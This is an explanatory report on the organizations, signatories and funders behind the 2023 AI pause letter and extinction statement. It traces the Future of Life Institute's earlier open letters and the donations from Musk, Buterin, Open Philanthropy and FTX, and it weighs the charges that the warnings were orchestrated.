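# Advocacy organizations and funders behind the 2023 AI extinction statements

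## The two statements, the organizations and the question of credibility

In the spring of 2023, two American nonprofit organizations, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, each published a short statement warning that advanced artificial intelligence could end human control over the world, or human life. Thousands of people signed, including the world's two most cited computer scientists. The heads of leading AI companies also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Politicians took up the warning, and in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the words "risk of extinction from AI" before the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in a review of research on AI and existential risk.

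On the day the second statement appeared, *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) was already asking whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Since then, some critics have accused the AI companies of using talk of extinction to their own advantage, while others have accused the nonprofits and the philanthropists who finance them of manufacturing the alarm.

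### The two texts

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), known as the pause letter, is dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI labs to begin a public and verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released eight days earlier. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Its other demands included independent audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter, and 27,565 by 5 May; the institute's online counter has since reached 31,810. The best-known signatories include Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; and the Apple co-founder Steve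 Wozniak. The institute's selection of prominent signatories does not include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, whose work a pause would have stopped.

The extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed on 30 May 2023. Its single 22-word sentence reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." It does not propose measures, set a deadline or name an addressee. Popular Science, in *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, counted more than 350 signatories at the launch, and over 700 people have now signed. Bengio signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, also signed. This time the signatories included the three company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*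 (2023) pointed out that leaders of Meta did not sign.

Because the two statements were worded differently, signing them meant different things. The pause letter presents its gravest fears as questions about whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might "replace us" and whether we should risk "loss of control of our civilization". It also includes questions about propaganda and lost jobs, and never uses the word "extinction". A person who worried mainly about disinformation could therefore sign in March without believing that AI might kill everyone, but could not sign the May statement on that basis. The May statement did not commit signatories to stopping anything, which partly explains why company heads who had not signed the March letter could sign this one. Bengio, Russell and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, were among those who signed both.

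### The organizations, a funder and a movement

The Future of Life Institute dates from 2014. Its founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The institute funds research and does policy advocacy. According to its *Our mission*, this advocacy should "bridge the gap" between experts and public institutions.

The Center for AI Safety is younger and started as a research organization. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded it in San Francisco in 2022. Its *About us* page divides its work into research, training and equipping other researchers, and advocacy, which includes technical advice to governments.

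Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of work on AI risk in 2023. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good and act on them through donations and careers. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, lists the creation of research on AI alignment (how to keep AI systems acting on human values) among its achievements, alongside malaria nets and pandemic planning. It also credits people from the movement with helping to start Russell's research center at Berkeley and the alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. So ties between the movement,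 the scientists and the companies existed well before 2023, and the movement publicizes them.

### What securitization means

Political scientists describe warnings of this kind with the vocabulary of securitization, the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, gives the example of President François Hollande, who declared that "France is at war" after the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015. His declaration was a securitizing move, a public claim that something's existence is threatened and that it needs urgent protection. The thing under threat, here France and its people, is called the referent object. Hollande needed to convince an audience, above all the French public. The exceptional measures were immediate border controls and a state of emergency that gave the security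 forces controversial powers at home. Hollande's move succeeded, but if the audience had rejected it, there would have been no securitization.

Calling something a securitizing move does not imply that it is false; the attacks in Paris, for example, did happen. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) states that a successful securitization shows that someone portrayed a threat persuasively, but leaves open whether the threat is real. The scholars who use the theory are less neutral than its definitions, and most of them distrust securitization because of what governments use emergencies to justify.

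In the AI warnings, the referent object is humanity. Theorists use the term "macro-securitisation" when the referent object is the planet or the whole species. *Existential security* (Hobson, 2023) traces this usage to the theory's founders. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts from government, technical and scientific organizations, and the press, and found that the technical and scientific organizations mostly presented AI in this way. Compared with the French example, though, both 2023 texts are incomplete. The pause letter includes something close to an exceptional measure, a government moratorium, but hedges the threat, while the extinction statement puts the threat starkly but proposes no specific measure.

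Neither nonprofit could have done what Hollande did, because neither can impose anything on anyone. Securitization theory calls influential outsiders functional actors. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde defined a functional actor in 1998 as one who "significantly influences decisions in the field of security" without being the referent object or the one who calls for security on its behalf. Scholars dispute how much that category covers. Rita Floyd's *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* puts securitization requesters in a separate category because they lack the power to take exceptional measures and ask a stronger actor, usually a government, to take them.

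### Why it matters who organized the warnings

Few readers of either statement could check for themselves whether AI might escape human control, so they had to rely on who was warning them. Bareis and colleagues, who consider much of the writing on existential risk speculative, grant that the support of acclaimed scientists gives it "considerable legitimacy". Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts whose influence on policy rests on recognized knowledge. Floyd observes that this influence depends on whether others perceive the knowledge as objective, and adds that interested parties, such as the defense industry, sometimes lobby experts and pass off their interests as knowledge.

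Expert agreement is strong evidence when the experts reached their views separately, but weaker when one organizer picked whom to ask. Neither list of signatories shows how many people declined or never replied, so readers cannot use the lists to work out what share of AI researchers held the view. The lists do show that serious people held it, which much of the public did not know in 2023. The Center for AI Safety stated a similar aim, which was to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously.

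The credibility of the signatures depends heavily on how the center obtained them. According to the ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, the center released its statement after "convincing major industry players to come out publicly" with their concerns. If the center persuaded executives to say publicly what they already believed, the statement revealed their existing views. The signatures are much less credible if the center talked the executives into the belief, or if they signed for commercial reasons.

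Proof that the statements were part of an organized campaign would weaken the signatories' testimony as evidence, and readers who had relied on it would have to assess the arguments themselves. It would not show that the danger is unreal, since a paid expert can still be right.

### Three claims inside the charge of orchestration

The charge of orchestration is that the 2023 warnings came from a coordinated, funded campaign rather than independent judgement. It contains three claims, and each needs different evidence.

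| Claim | What would support it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination: the warnings followed a common plan, not separate judgement | Joint planning between the organizations; pressure on signatories; signatories who later disown the view | Signatories who had voiced the same fear earlier in their own words; similar warnings without an organizer |
| Money: funding shaped what people said | A donor's hand in the wording; positions that changed after a grant; funded experts markedly more alarmed than comparable unfunded ones | Positions older than the funding; unfunded experts who agree; grantees who contradict their funder |
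| Concealment: people behind the warnings hid their interests | Undisclosed payments or employers; insiders presented as independent | Disclosure at the time, where the audience would see it |

An accusation of hidden interests need not include a claim of coordination, as one recent version of the charge illustrates. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, starts from a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where cigarette executives agreed to answer the evidence against smoking with calls for more research. For AI, however, Kayser-Bril thinks opportunism is likelier than a secret meeting, and that executives promoted talk of existential risk because they saw that it drew attention away from present harms. Kayser-Bril also attributes the May text to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but the Center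 for AI Safety's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* states that the center "authored" it, and an account that leaves the center out cannot explain how the signatures came together.

**Coordination.** Nobody denies that the statements were coordinated in the weak sense that someone had to draft them and collect names. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and other experts, and with the heads of several nonprofits, and the remaining signatories learned of it when asked to sign. The overlap between the two lists of signatories does little to show whether they would have given the same warning unasked, because people who know each other would sign both, and so would people who had separately come to worry about the same thing.

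A grant to a signatory is weak evidence that the funder bought the signatory's opinion, since funders tend to choose people who already agree with them. When they do, the grant changes nobody's opinion, but it gives one opinion more researchers, staff and publicity than its rivals. Coefficient Giving (2025) takes credit for such an effect, writing that it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety from 2015. Funding on that scale can alter what the public hears.

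According to its *Finances* page, which describes its rules as of late 2026, the Future of Life Institute refuses money from large technology companies and from any AI company, and gives its largest donor, the programmer Vitalik Buterin, no role in decisions. At least one past donor, Tallinn, openly has a say in the institute's positions, voting as one of five directors under a conflict-of-interest policy. Rules written down in 2026 are weak evidence of what donors did in 2023, and the dates of gifts and drafts are stronger evidence.

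Some of the interests were visible to anyone who read the extinction statement, which showed that Altman ran OpenAI. The center sorts its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and it lists Hassabis and Amodei, who each head an AI company, among the scientists. Both are scientists, and their company titles appear beside their names, so the label doesn't conceal their stake, though it puts their expertise first. The pause letter identifies Musk as head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter but does not mention that he had provided the seed money for the institute's first grant program. Whether such an omission amounts to concealment depends on how easily a reader in 2023 could have found the fact elsewhere. Motives are harder to check than payments, because an executive who warned of extinction to make a product look powerful would have had no need to write that down.

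## The Future of Life Institute's open letters, 2015 to 2017

The Future of Life Institute had been organizing open letters for eight years when it published the pause letter in March 2023. The first, in January 2015, called only for research. By the end of 2017 the institute had also backed two letters against autonomous weapons, drawn up principles for AI research at a conference in California and paid for a short film about killer drones. Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Hassabis, Musk and Wozniak all signed the first letter, and each later signed at least one of the 2023 statements.

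### A request for research

The January 2015 letter grew out of a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organizers encouraged candor by admitting no journalists and promising that nobody would share a speaker's words without permission. Tallinn gave money for the meeting, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who then directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Tallinn had also co-founded. McMillan (2015), in *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds*, described Musk speaking on stage about an "intelligence explosion", an uncontrolled leap in the abilities of AI.

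The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, was much milder than the 2023 statements. It recommends more research on making AI systems do "what we want them to do" and refers to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) wrote the attached research agenda, which has the same title and covers software security, legal liability and how much control people should keep over weapons.

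Just over 70 people had signed the letter by 11 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included the three founders of DeepMind and the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading society of AI researchers. The total passed 4,000 within another week and is now 11,251. People could sign without taking a view about catastrophe, which partly explains why the list was so broad. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, signed this letter, but the leaders of Meta, Facebook's parent company, did not sign the extinction statement.

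Press coverage was more dramatic than the letter itself. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* said the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* said there had been "unfortunately few serious reviews" of the research agenda in the media.

### Musk's $10 million

On 15 January, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) carried the announcement, in which Musk cited "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" as his reason. He had spoken at their meeting and signed their letter. The coverage had moved far from the letter's wording, as in the Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*.

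The institute gave the money out through a competition, which Open Philanthropy helped fund and described in detail. The first round had a budget of about $6 million and drew nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it decided that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, and a review panel chose 37 projects. Amodei, who later became head of Anthropic, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and helped it assess the first applications.

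The winning projects included work on how AI systems could learn human preferences, AI's economic effects, and systems that explain their decisions. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control, and $1.5 million for a research center that Oxford and Cambridge would run. Tallinn had co-founded both the Cambridge partner, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the institute funding it. Several grants went to people who had signed the letter, including Russell.

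In 2023, critics of the pause letter brought up Musk's gift. The gift shows that the institute's early grant-making depended on one very rich man, and that some signatories gained from the cause they had endorsed. It is weaker evidence that people signed for the money. Russell and the DeepMind founders had signed before Musk announced the gift, although people at the closed meeting may have known that money was coming. Newspapers reported the gift at once, so it was not a secret.

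Open Philanthropy also wrote that the first round contained "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than the institute's information had implied, and that the institute had an incentive to present the process favorably because it was raising money at the same time. Open Philanthropy published these criticisms after the institute's staff had reviewed the page.

### The 2015 letter against autonomous weapons

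Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, released the next letter on 28 July 2015 at the opening of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires, one of the field's main gatherings. Journalists had received the text under embargo. The press release, reproduced in Robohub's *World’s leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015), names Russell as one of the drafters. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), the institute hosted the letter and verified the signatures.

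This time the signatories made a specific demand, "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They argued that such weapons need no rare materials, so once one major power builds them, others will follow and mass production will make them cheap. Terrorists and dictators would then get them through the black market. The signatories also said they had their own interest in a ban, because AI weapons might provoke a public backlash against their whole field.

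More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed the letter at its launch. A day later, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700, along with more than 11,000 other people. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) noted that the signatories included Hassabis, 21 members of DeepMind's technical staff, and at least 14 current and past presidents of professional associations. Newspapers including the Guardian and The New York Times covered the letter, but much of the attention went to Musk, Wozniak, Stephen Hawking and Noam Chomsky, none of whom was an AI researcher.

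The weapons letter entered an existing dispute, whereas the January letter had no opponent or deadline. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of disarmament groups, had been working for a ban since 2013. Governments were discussing one under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, through which states had already banned blinding lasers. Russell had addressed their meeting in April 2015, and they were due to decide in November whether to continue. The researchers therefore added technical authority to the campaign's demand, and anyone could later check whether governments had met it. A request for more research, like the January letter's, is harder to refuse, and one large donation can make it look successful.

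In December 2016 the convention's members agreed to begin formal talks. Walsh, an organizer of the letter, credited it with having "helped push this issue up the agenda". He was assessing his own work, and governments had taken up the subject before the letter existed, but the letter did give the disarmament groups thousands of expert supporters.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the institute held a second invitation-only conference, at Asilomar in California, with more than 100 participants. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organizers produced a shared set of principles. They compiled a list from existing reports, surveyed the participants before the meeting, and then revised the list. Small groups reworked it at the conference, sometimes producing several versions of one principle. The organizers then polled everyone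 on each version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported, which shows strong agreement, though only among people the institute had invited.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover subjects ranging from privacy to an arms race in autonomous weapons, which "should be avoided". Principle 21 covers "catastrophic or existential risks", which neither of the 2015 letters had mentioned, and calls for planning against them in proportion to "their expected impact". A sceptic who thought the expected impact was close to zero could sign that without contradiction. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* lists the signatories as 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others.

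One of them, the computer scientist Dan Weld, publicly objected to the document's general direction. Weld agreed that nobody should assume an upper limit on what AI can do, but thought this principle suggested that superhuman AI would arrive very soon, which he called "a distraction" from nearer problems such as lost jobs. The institute published his objection on its website, but the list of signatories does not mention it.

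### The founders' letter and "Slaughterbots"

Walsh released a second weapons letter in August 2017, when the same AI conference met in Melbourne. The letter's 116 signatories, from 26 countries, had founded AI or robotics companies. According to the press release in the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), only one company had formally called for a ban until then, so industry support was new. Some of the signatories had already backed the 2015 letter. Russell, who had helped to draft that letter as a Berkeley professor, signed this one as vice-president of the company Bayesian Logic. Bengio, Hinton, Hassabis and Musk also signed as founders.

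The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) implored governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The letter does not use the word "ban", but the press release asked for one. Fortune (2017) described the letter as "more circumspect", while IEEE Spectrum reported that the founders who signed it were urging the UN to ban the weapons. A signatory who had agreed only to the cautious text would therefore have appeared in the news as a supporter of a ban.

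Walsh had timed the letter's release for the day the UN's new group of government experts was due to meet for the first time. The meeting was cancelled because some states had not paid their contributions, but the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots drew diplomats' attention to the letter later that month, in a statement at an event held by Germany (Human Rights Watch, 2017).

The experts finally met in November, and campaigners brought a film to the meeting. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that the idea for the film came from a failure to communicate. A senior American defense official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films, but Russell was worried that weapons without human operators allow a few people to kill on any scale they like. Russell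 wrote a one-page outline, a production company turned it into a script, and the institute paid for the film.

In the eight-minute film "Slaughterbots", a fictional chief executive shows off tiny drones that recognize faces and kill. Cussins (2017) reported in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* that Russell presented the film in Geneva at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The film reached far more people than any of the letters. In *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021), the Future of Life Institute claims it had more than 70 million views.

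At the end of the film, Russell warns that the technology already exists. He was more exact with Crowder, saying that all the components existed but that building such a weapon would still take "a good engineering effort", which he guessed a wartime crash program could complete in less than two years. The government experts agreed to continue talking in 2018. Russell called this "a small victory" and put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even.

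### What the campaigns achieved

A week-long UN conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia. The Future of Life Institute had co-sponsored a forum in September at which ministers called for negotiations, and Tegmark complained afterwards that states were content to "just talk about the issue, for the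 14th year".

Belfield's assessment in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) still holds. Belfield treats AI researchers as an epistemic community and found that they had put autonomous weapons "firmly on the international agenda" but had not won a ban or stopped military research. Belfield also credits them with shaping the early debate about safe and beneficial AI, and notes that other groups published more than a dozen sets of principles after Asilomar. Belfield worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had received some of Musk's money, and so was assessing colleagues and allies. This makes the finding on weapons more persuasive, because Belfield was acknowledging that they had failed.

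Protests aimed at employers and universities brought quicker results. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of a South Korean university, KAIST, over a suspected weapons project, and the university soon promised not to work on such weapons. That same month, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract, and in June Google decided not to renew it. These signatories could withhold their collaboration or labor, while those who signed the letters to the UN had no comparable leverage over Russia or the United States.

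### The recurring steps

The institute and its allies built their campaigns from the same five steps: a closed meeting of experts, a short text, famous first signatories, a release timed to an event, and then public signing. No campaign clearly included all five. The texts that came out of closed meetings were not timed to a separate event, and the two weapons letters, which were, had no known closed meeting.

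| Text | Closed meeting beforehand | Event used for the release | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | San Juan | None beyond the meeting itself | Over 70 at first, now 11,251 |
| Weapons letter, July 2015 | None known | AI conference in Buenos Aires, between two UN meetings | About 2,000 at first, now 34,378 |
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Asilomar | None beyond the meeting itself | 5,720 |
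| Founders' letter, August 2017 | None known | AI conference in Melbourne, on the planned first day of UN talks | 116, company founders only |

The first signatories did the most to make the letters credible. Presidents of professional associations know their field and risk their standing in it when they sign, and DeepMind's staff were opposing a use of their own technology. Releasing the weapons letters at an AI conference also helped, because it showed them to the people best able to dispute them. The later signature totals add much less credibility, since by January 2016 only about 15% of those who had signed the first weapons letter were AI or robotics researchers.

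The closed meetings are the easiest step to attack. Privacy lets people disagree without embarrassment, but it also prevents outsiders from learning who objected and what the organizers left out. Speakers in San Juan discussed an intelligence explosion, while the public letter that followed referred to "potential pitfalls". People who suspect a common plan can point to that difference, but the organizers may just have chosen wording that most researchers could accept. Asilomar partly addressed these problems because the institute published its procedure and let participants change the text before endorsing it, an opportunity most signatories of the pause letter did not have.

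## The funders and the collapse of FTX, 2017 to early 2023

When the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter in March 2023, it had a reserve from a single donor's gift two years earlier, worth more than half a billion dollars when given. The Center for AI Safety had no such reserve. One of its two largest publicly known donors, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, and the center then relied heavily on the other, Open Philanthropy.

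### The Future of Life Institute's windfall

The institute was small for its first seven years. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show about $13.5 million in total contributions from 2014 to 2020. Musk's 2015 gift of $10 million would make up about three-quarters of that, if all of it passed through the institute's accounts. *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, from InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups, lists the Musk Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Founders Pledge as funders. Tallinn also gave money. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, puts Open Philanthropy's support at $1.9 million and that of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grant-maker, at $500,000. Most of Open Philanthropy's money went into the 2015 research competition. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists four later grants,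 made from 2017 to 2020, none above $250,000. In 2020 the institute raised $481,825 from all sources.

In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute a vast quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. According to *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024), someone had apparently given him the coins only days before. That same month, he sent an Indian Covid relief fund over 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins along with other tokens, worth an estimated $1.2 billion in total, according to *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021). Buterin worries about AI, and wrote in November 2023 that it could "end humanity for good", but in 2021 he was giving away a windfall, and the larger known share went to pandemic relief.

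The institute's spokesperson, Ben Cumming, told Bordelon that the gift was ultimately worth $665.8 million, about fifty times everything the institute had raised before. The institute valued the gift at €603 million in the European Union's transparency register, where organizations that lobby EU institutions declare their funding.

The Future of Life Institute never had that much to spend. According to its 2021 tax filing, it lost $123.6 million on asset sales that year. It had started the year with only $2.4 million, so nearly all of that loss must have come from the gift, leaving roughly $540 million. The institute lost another $150.8 million on investments in 2022, according to its accounts. By the end of that year, falling prices had reduced the gift's original value by about 40%.

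### Where the money went

Between the end of 2021 and the end of 2022, the institute's net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million. Most of the drop came from the $372.7 million it gave to other charities in a single year. The largest known recipient was the new Lightcone Foundation, which received $162.6 million. A copy of that foundation's 2022 tax filing, published by Siviq, lists four board members, all of them founders of the institute: Tegmark, Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre and Mihaela Chita-Tegmark. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile for grant-seekers, also lists $25 million for a second related body, the Future of Life Foundation, which planned to start three to five new organizations a year.

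Cumming told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of the gift had gone to a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which the giver recommends later grants) and to other nonprofits that mainly manage assets. He called this a "routine setup", but it makes the institute look much poorer than it is. Its own net assets were $1.2 million at the end of 2023. Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 report that one donor supplied 99% of its revenue. The Lightcone Foundation gave $45.2 million that year, so it must have been that donor, and the institute was in effect drawing on its own endowment.

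The institute disclosed its main source of wealth late and in a place few people look, which is a fair criticism but a weaker one than the claim that the people behind the warnings hid their interests. American charities have to publish their tax filings but can leave out donors' names, so the institute's 2021 filing showed $670.5 million in contributions without identifying who gave it. The institute disclosed Buterin's gift in its EU entry, submitted in 2023, but Bordelon could still describe the sum as "previously unreported" in March 2024. Critics who linked the pause letter to Musk's money in 2023 were focusing on a donor whose 2015 gift was less than a sixtieth of Buterin's.

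Little evidence suggests that the gift came with conditions. The Future of Life Institute calls it "unconditional", and classified all its net assets as free of donor restrictions in its 2022 and 2023 accounts. The institute had already been organizing letters about AI for six years when it received the gift, so the money cannot explain why it held its views.

The money changed what the institute could do and what its leaders earned. According to ProPublica, Tegmark, its president, took no pay from it from 2014 to 2021 and received $466,421 in 2022. Aguirre's pay rose that year from $62,118 to $391,144. Both now had a financial stake in the institute's work continuing, though they had taken up the cause long before the institute paid them.

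In 2023 the institute spent $5.4 million on its own programs and gave $9.9 million to other charities. It spent $180,000 on lobbying Congress, and Cumming said the institute's charitable status capped such spending at $1 million a year.

Tallinn's position is more awkward than Buterin's. Besides being a donor and a director, he has invested in both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Bordelon reported. The institute's ban on money from AI companies does not stop it from taking money from people who own shares in them. But a six-month pause would have delayed work at the companies he had invested in. Explaining the pause letter by his investments requires assuming that he expected later regulation to help those companies more than a pause would hurt them.

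### The Center for AI Safety's two donors

The Center for AI Safety started with far less funding. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to it in 2022, according to a court motion described in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety* dates the payments between May and September of that year, the center's first.

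Open Philanthropy made its first large grant to the Center for AI Safety in November 2022, the month FTX failed. Its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records $5,160,000 for the center's usual work. Open Philanthropy could easily have been considering a grant of this size before anyone knew FTX was in trouble, though the timing makes it look like a rescue.

Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* lists a further grant of $1,433,000 in February 2023 for philosophers working on AI safety, a workshop, and prizes at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* lists another $4,025,729 in April. Including these two grants, Open Philanthropy awarded the center about $10.6 million in the six months before it published the extinction statement.

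| Recipient | Donor | Sum | Date | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Elon Musk | $10 million | January 2015 | Research grants |
| Future of Life Institute | Open Philanthropy | About $1.9 million in total | From 2015 | Research competition, general support |
| Future of Life Institute | Vitalik Buterin | $665.8 million, by the institute's valuation | May 2021 | None; the gift was unconditional |
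| Center for AI Safety | FTX | At least $6.5 million | May to September 2022 | Donations |
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | $5,160,000 | November 2022 | General support |
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | $1,433,000 | February 2023 | Philosophy fellowship, workshop, prizes |
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | $4,025,729 | April 2023 | General support |
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | $1,866,559 | October 2023 | General support for about a year |

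In November 2022 Open Philanthropy described the center's work as "technical research and field-building", meaning the recruitment and training of researchers. It added "advocacy" when describing its April 2023 grant, and the center published the extinction statement in May 2023. Open Philanthropy probably knew by April that it was funding an organization that did public advocacy, although it could have written the description later, once the statement was famous. At most, the added word shows that the funder knew about the advocacy, not that it helped write the statement.

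Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* gave the center about a year's running costs and ended the funder's support. This is also modest evidence against the idea that the center spoke for Open Philanthropy, since a funder that had commissioned the statement would have had good reason to keep supporting the center after the statement's success. The evidence is only modest because funders leave for many reasons.

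### The Future Fund and the bankruptcy

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a follower of effective altruism who had said he meant to give away most of his fortune. In February 2022 his foundation opened the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects, with AI risk among its main areas. The fund took applications from the public, and its staff also sought out projects. More unusually, it gave budgets to outside experts, who could recommend grants to people they knew. These methods distributed money quickly and made many small organizations and individual researchers dependent on one very new fortune.

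FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Grantees who had already been paid risked having to return the money. The lawyers and managers running FTX's bankruptcy estate had a duty to recover what they could for customers and creditors, and they alleged that some of the money FTX had given away belonged to customers. Bankruptcy law can require a charity to return such a gift even if the charity did not know where the money came from.

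Some grantees returned all the money FTX had given them. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers, did so in a settlement, which it announced to other grantees in *BERI returns all FTX funds*. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $22.5 million, roughly the amount FTX had given it in 2022. In an EA Forum discussion under *habryka's quick takes*, Effective Ventures assured donors that it had already secured the funding and that none of its projects would have to contribute more.

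According to crypto.news, FTX's bankruptcy estate and the Center for AI Safety spoke by phone in August 2023 and exchanged emails in early October, but the estate complained that the center had not responded to its requests for a voluntary account of the payments. On 25 October the estate asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for permission to subpoena records of any payments from FTX and of the center's communications and agreements with the company and its former executives. The motion did not seek the return of the money or imply that the center had taken part in FTX's fraud.

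Recovering the money then became less urgent for the estate because of rising cryptocurrency prices and FTX's stake in Anthropic, the American Bankruptcy Institute reported. On 7 October 2024 the court approved a plan that would repay customers and creditors an average of 118%, according to CoinDesk (2024). The time limit for new claims ran out a month later. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the EA Forum, explained that grantees should now be safe unless the estate had already filed a complaint against them or they had signed an agreement extending the deadline. The center's liability after that date therefore depended on whether it had settled, signed such an agreement or already been sued.

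### Effects on the 2023 campaigns

Part of the damage to the Center for AI Safety was financial. It lost a donor that had given it more in 2022 than Open Philanthropy had, and from November onward a cautious manager would have treated the $6.5 million as money the center might owe. Open Philanthropy's grants more than covered that sum but made the center more reliant on one funder. The collapse is unlikely to have hurt the Future of Life Institute in the same way, because its wealth came from Buterin and predated the Future Fund by nine months.

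The damage to reputation spread much further. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* introduced effective altruism as a movement "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried" in a sentence about Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. That same month, Nover's *Hard Numbers* introduced the Center for AI Safety as the recipient of $6.5 million from Bankman-Fried. The Center had in fact received that money, whereas Politico linked Open Philanthropy to the scandal through a shared philosophy.

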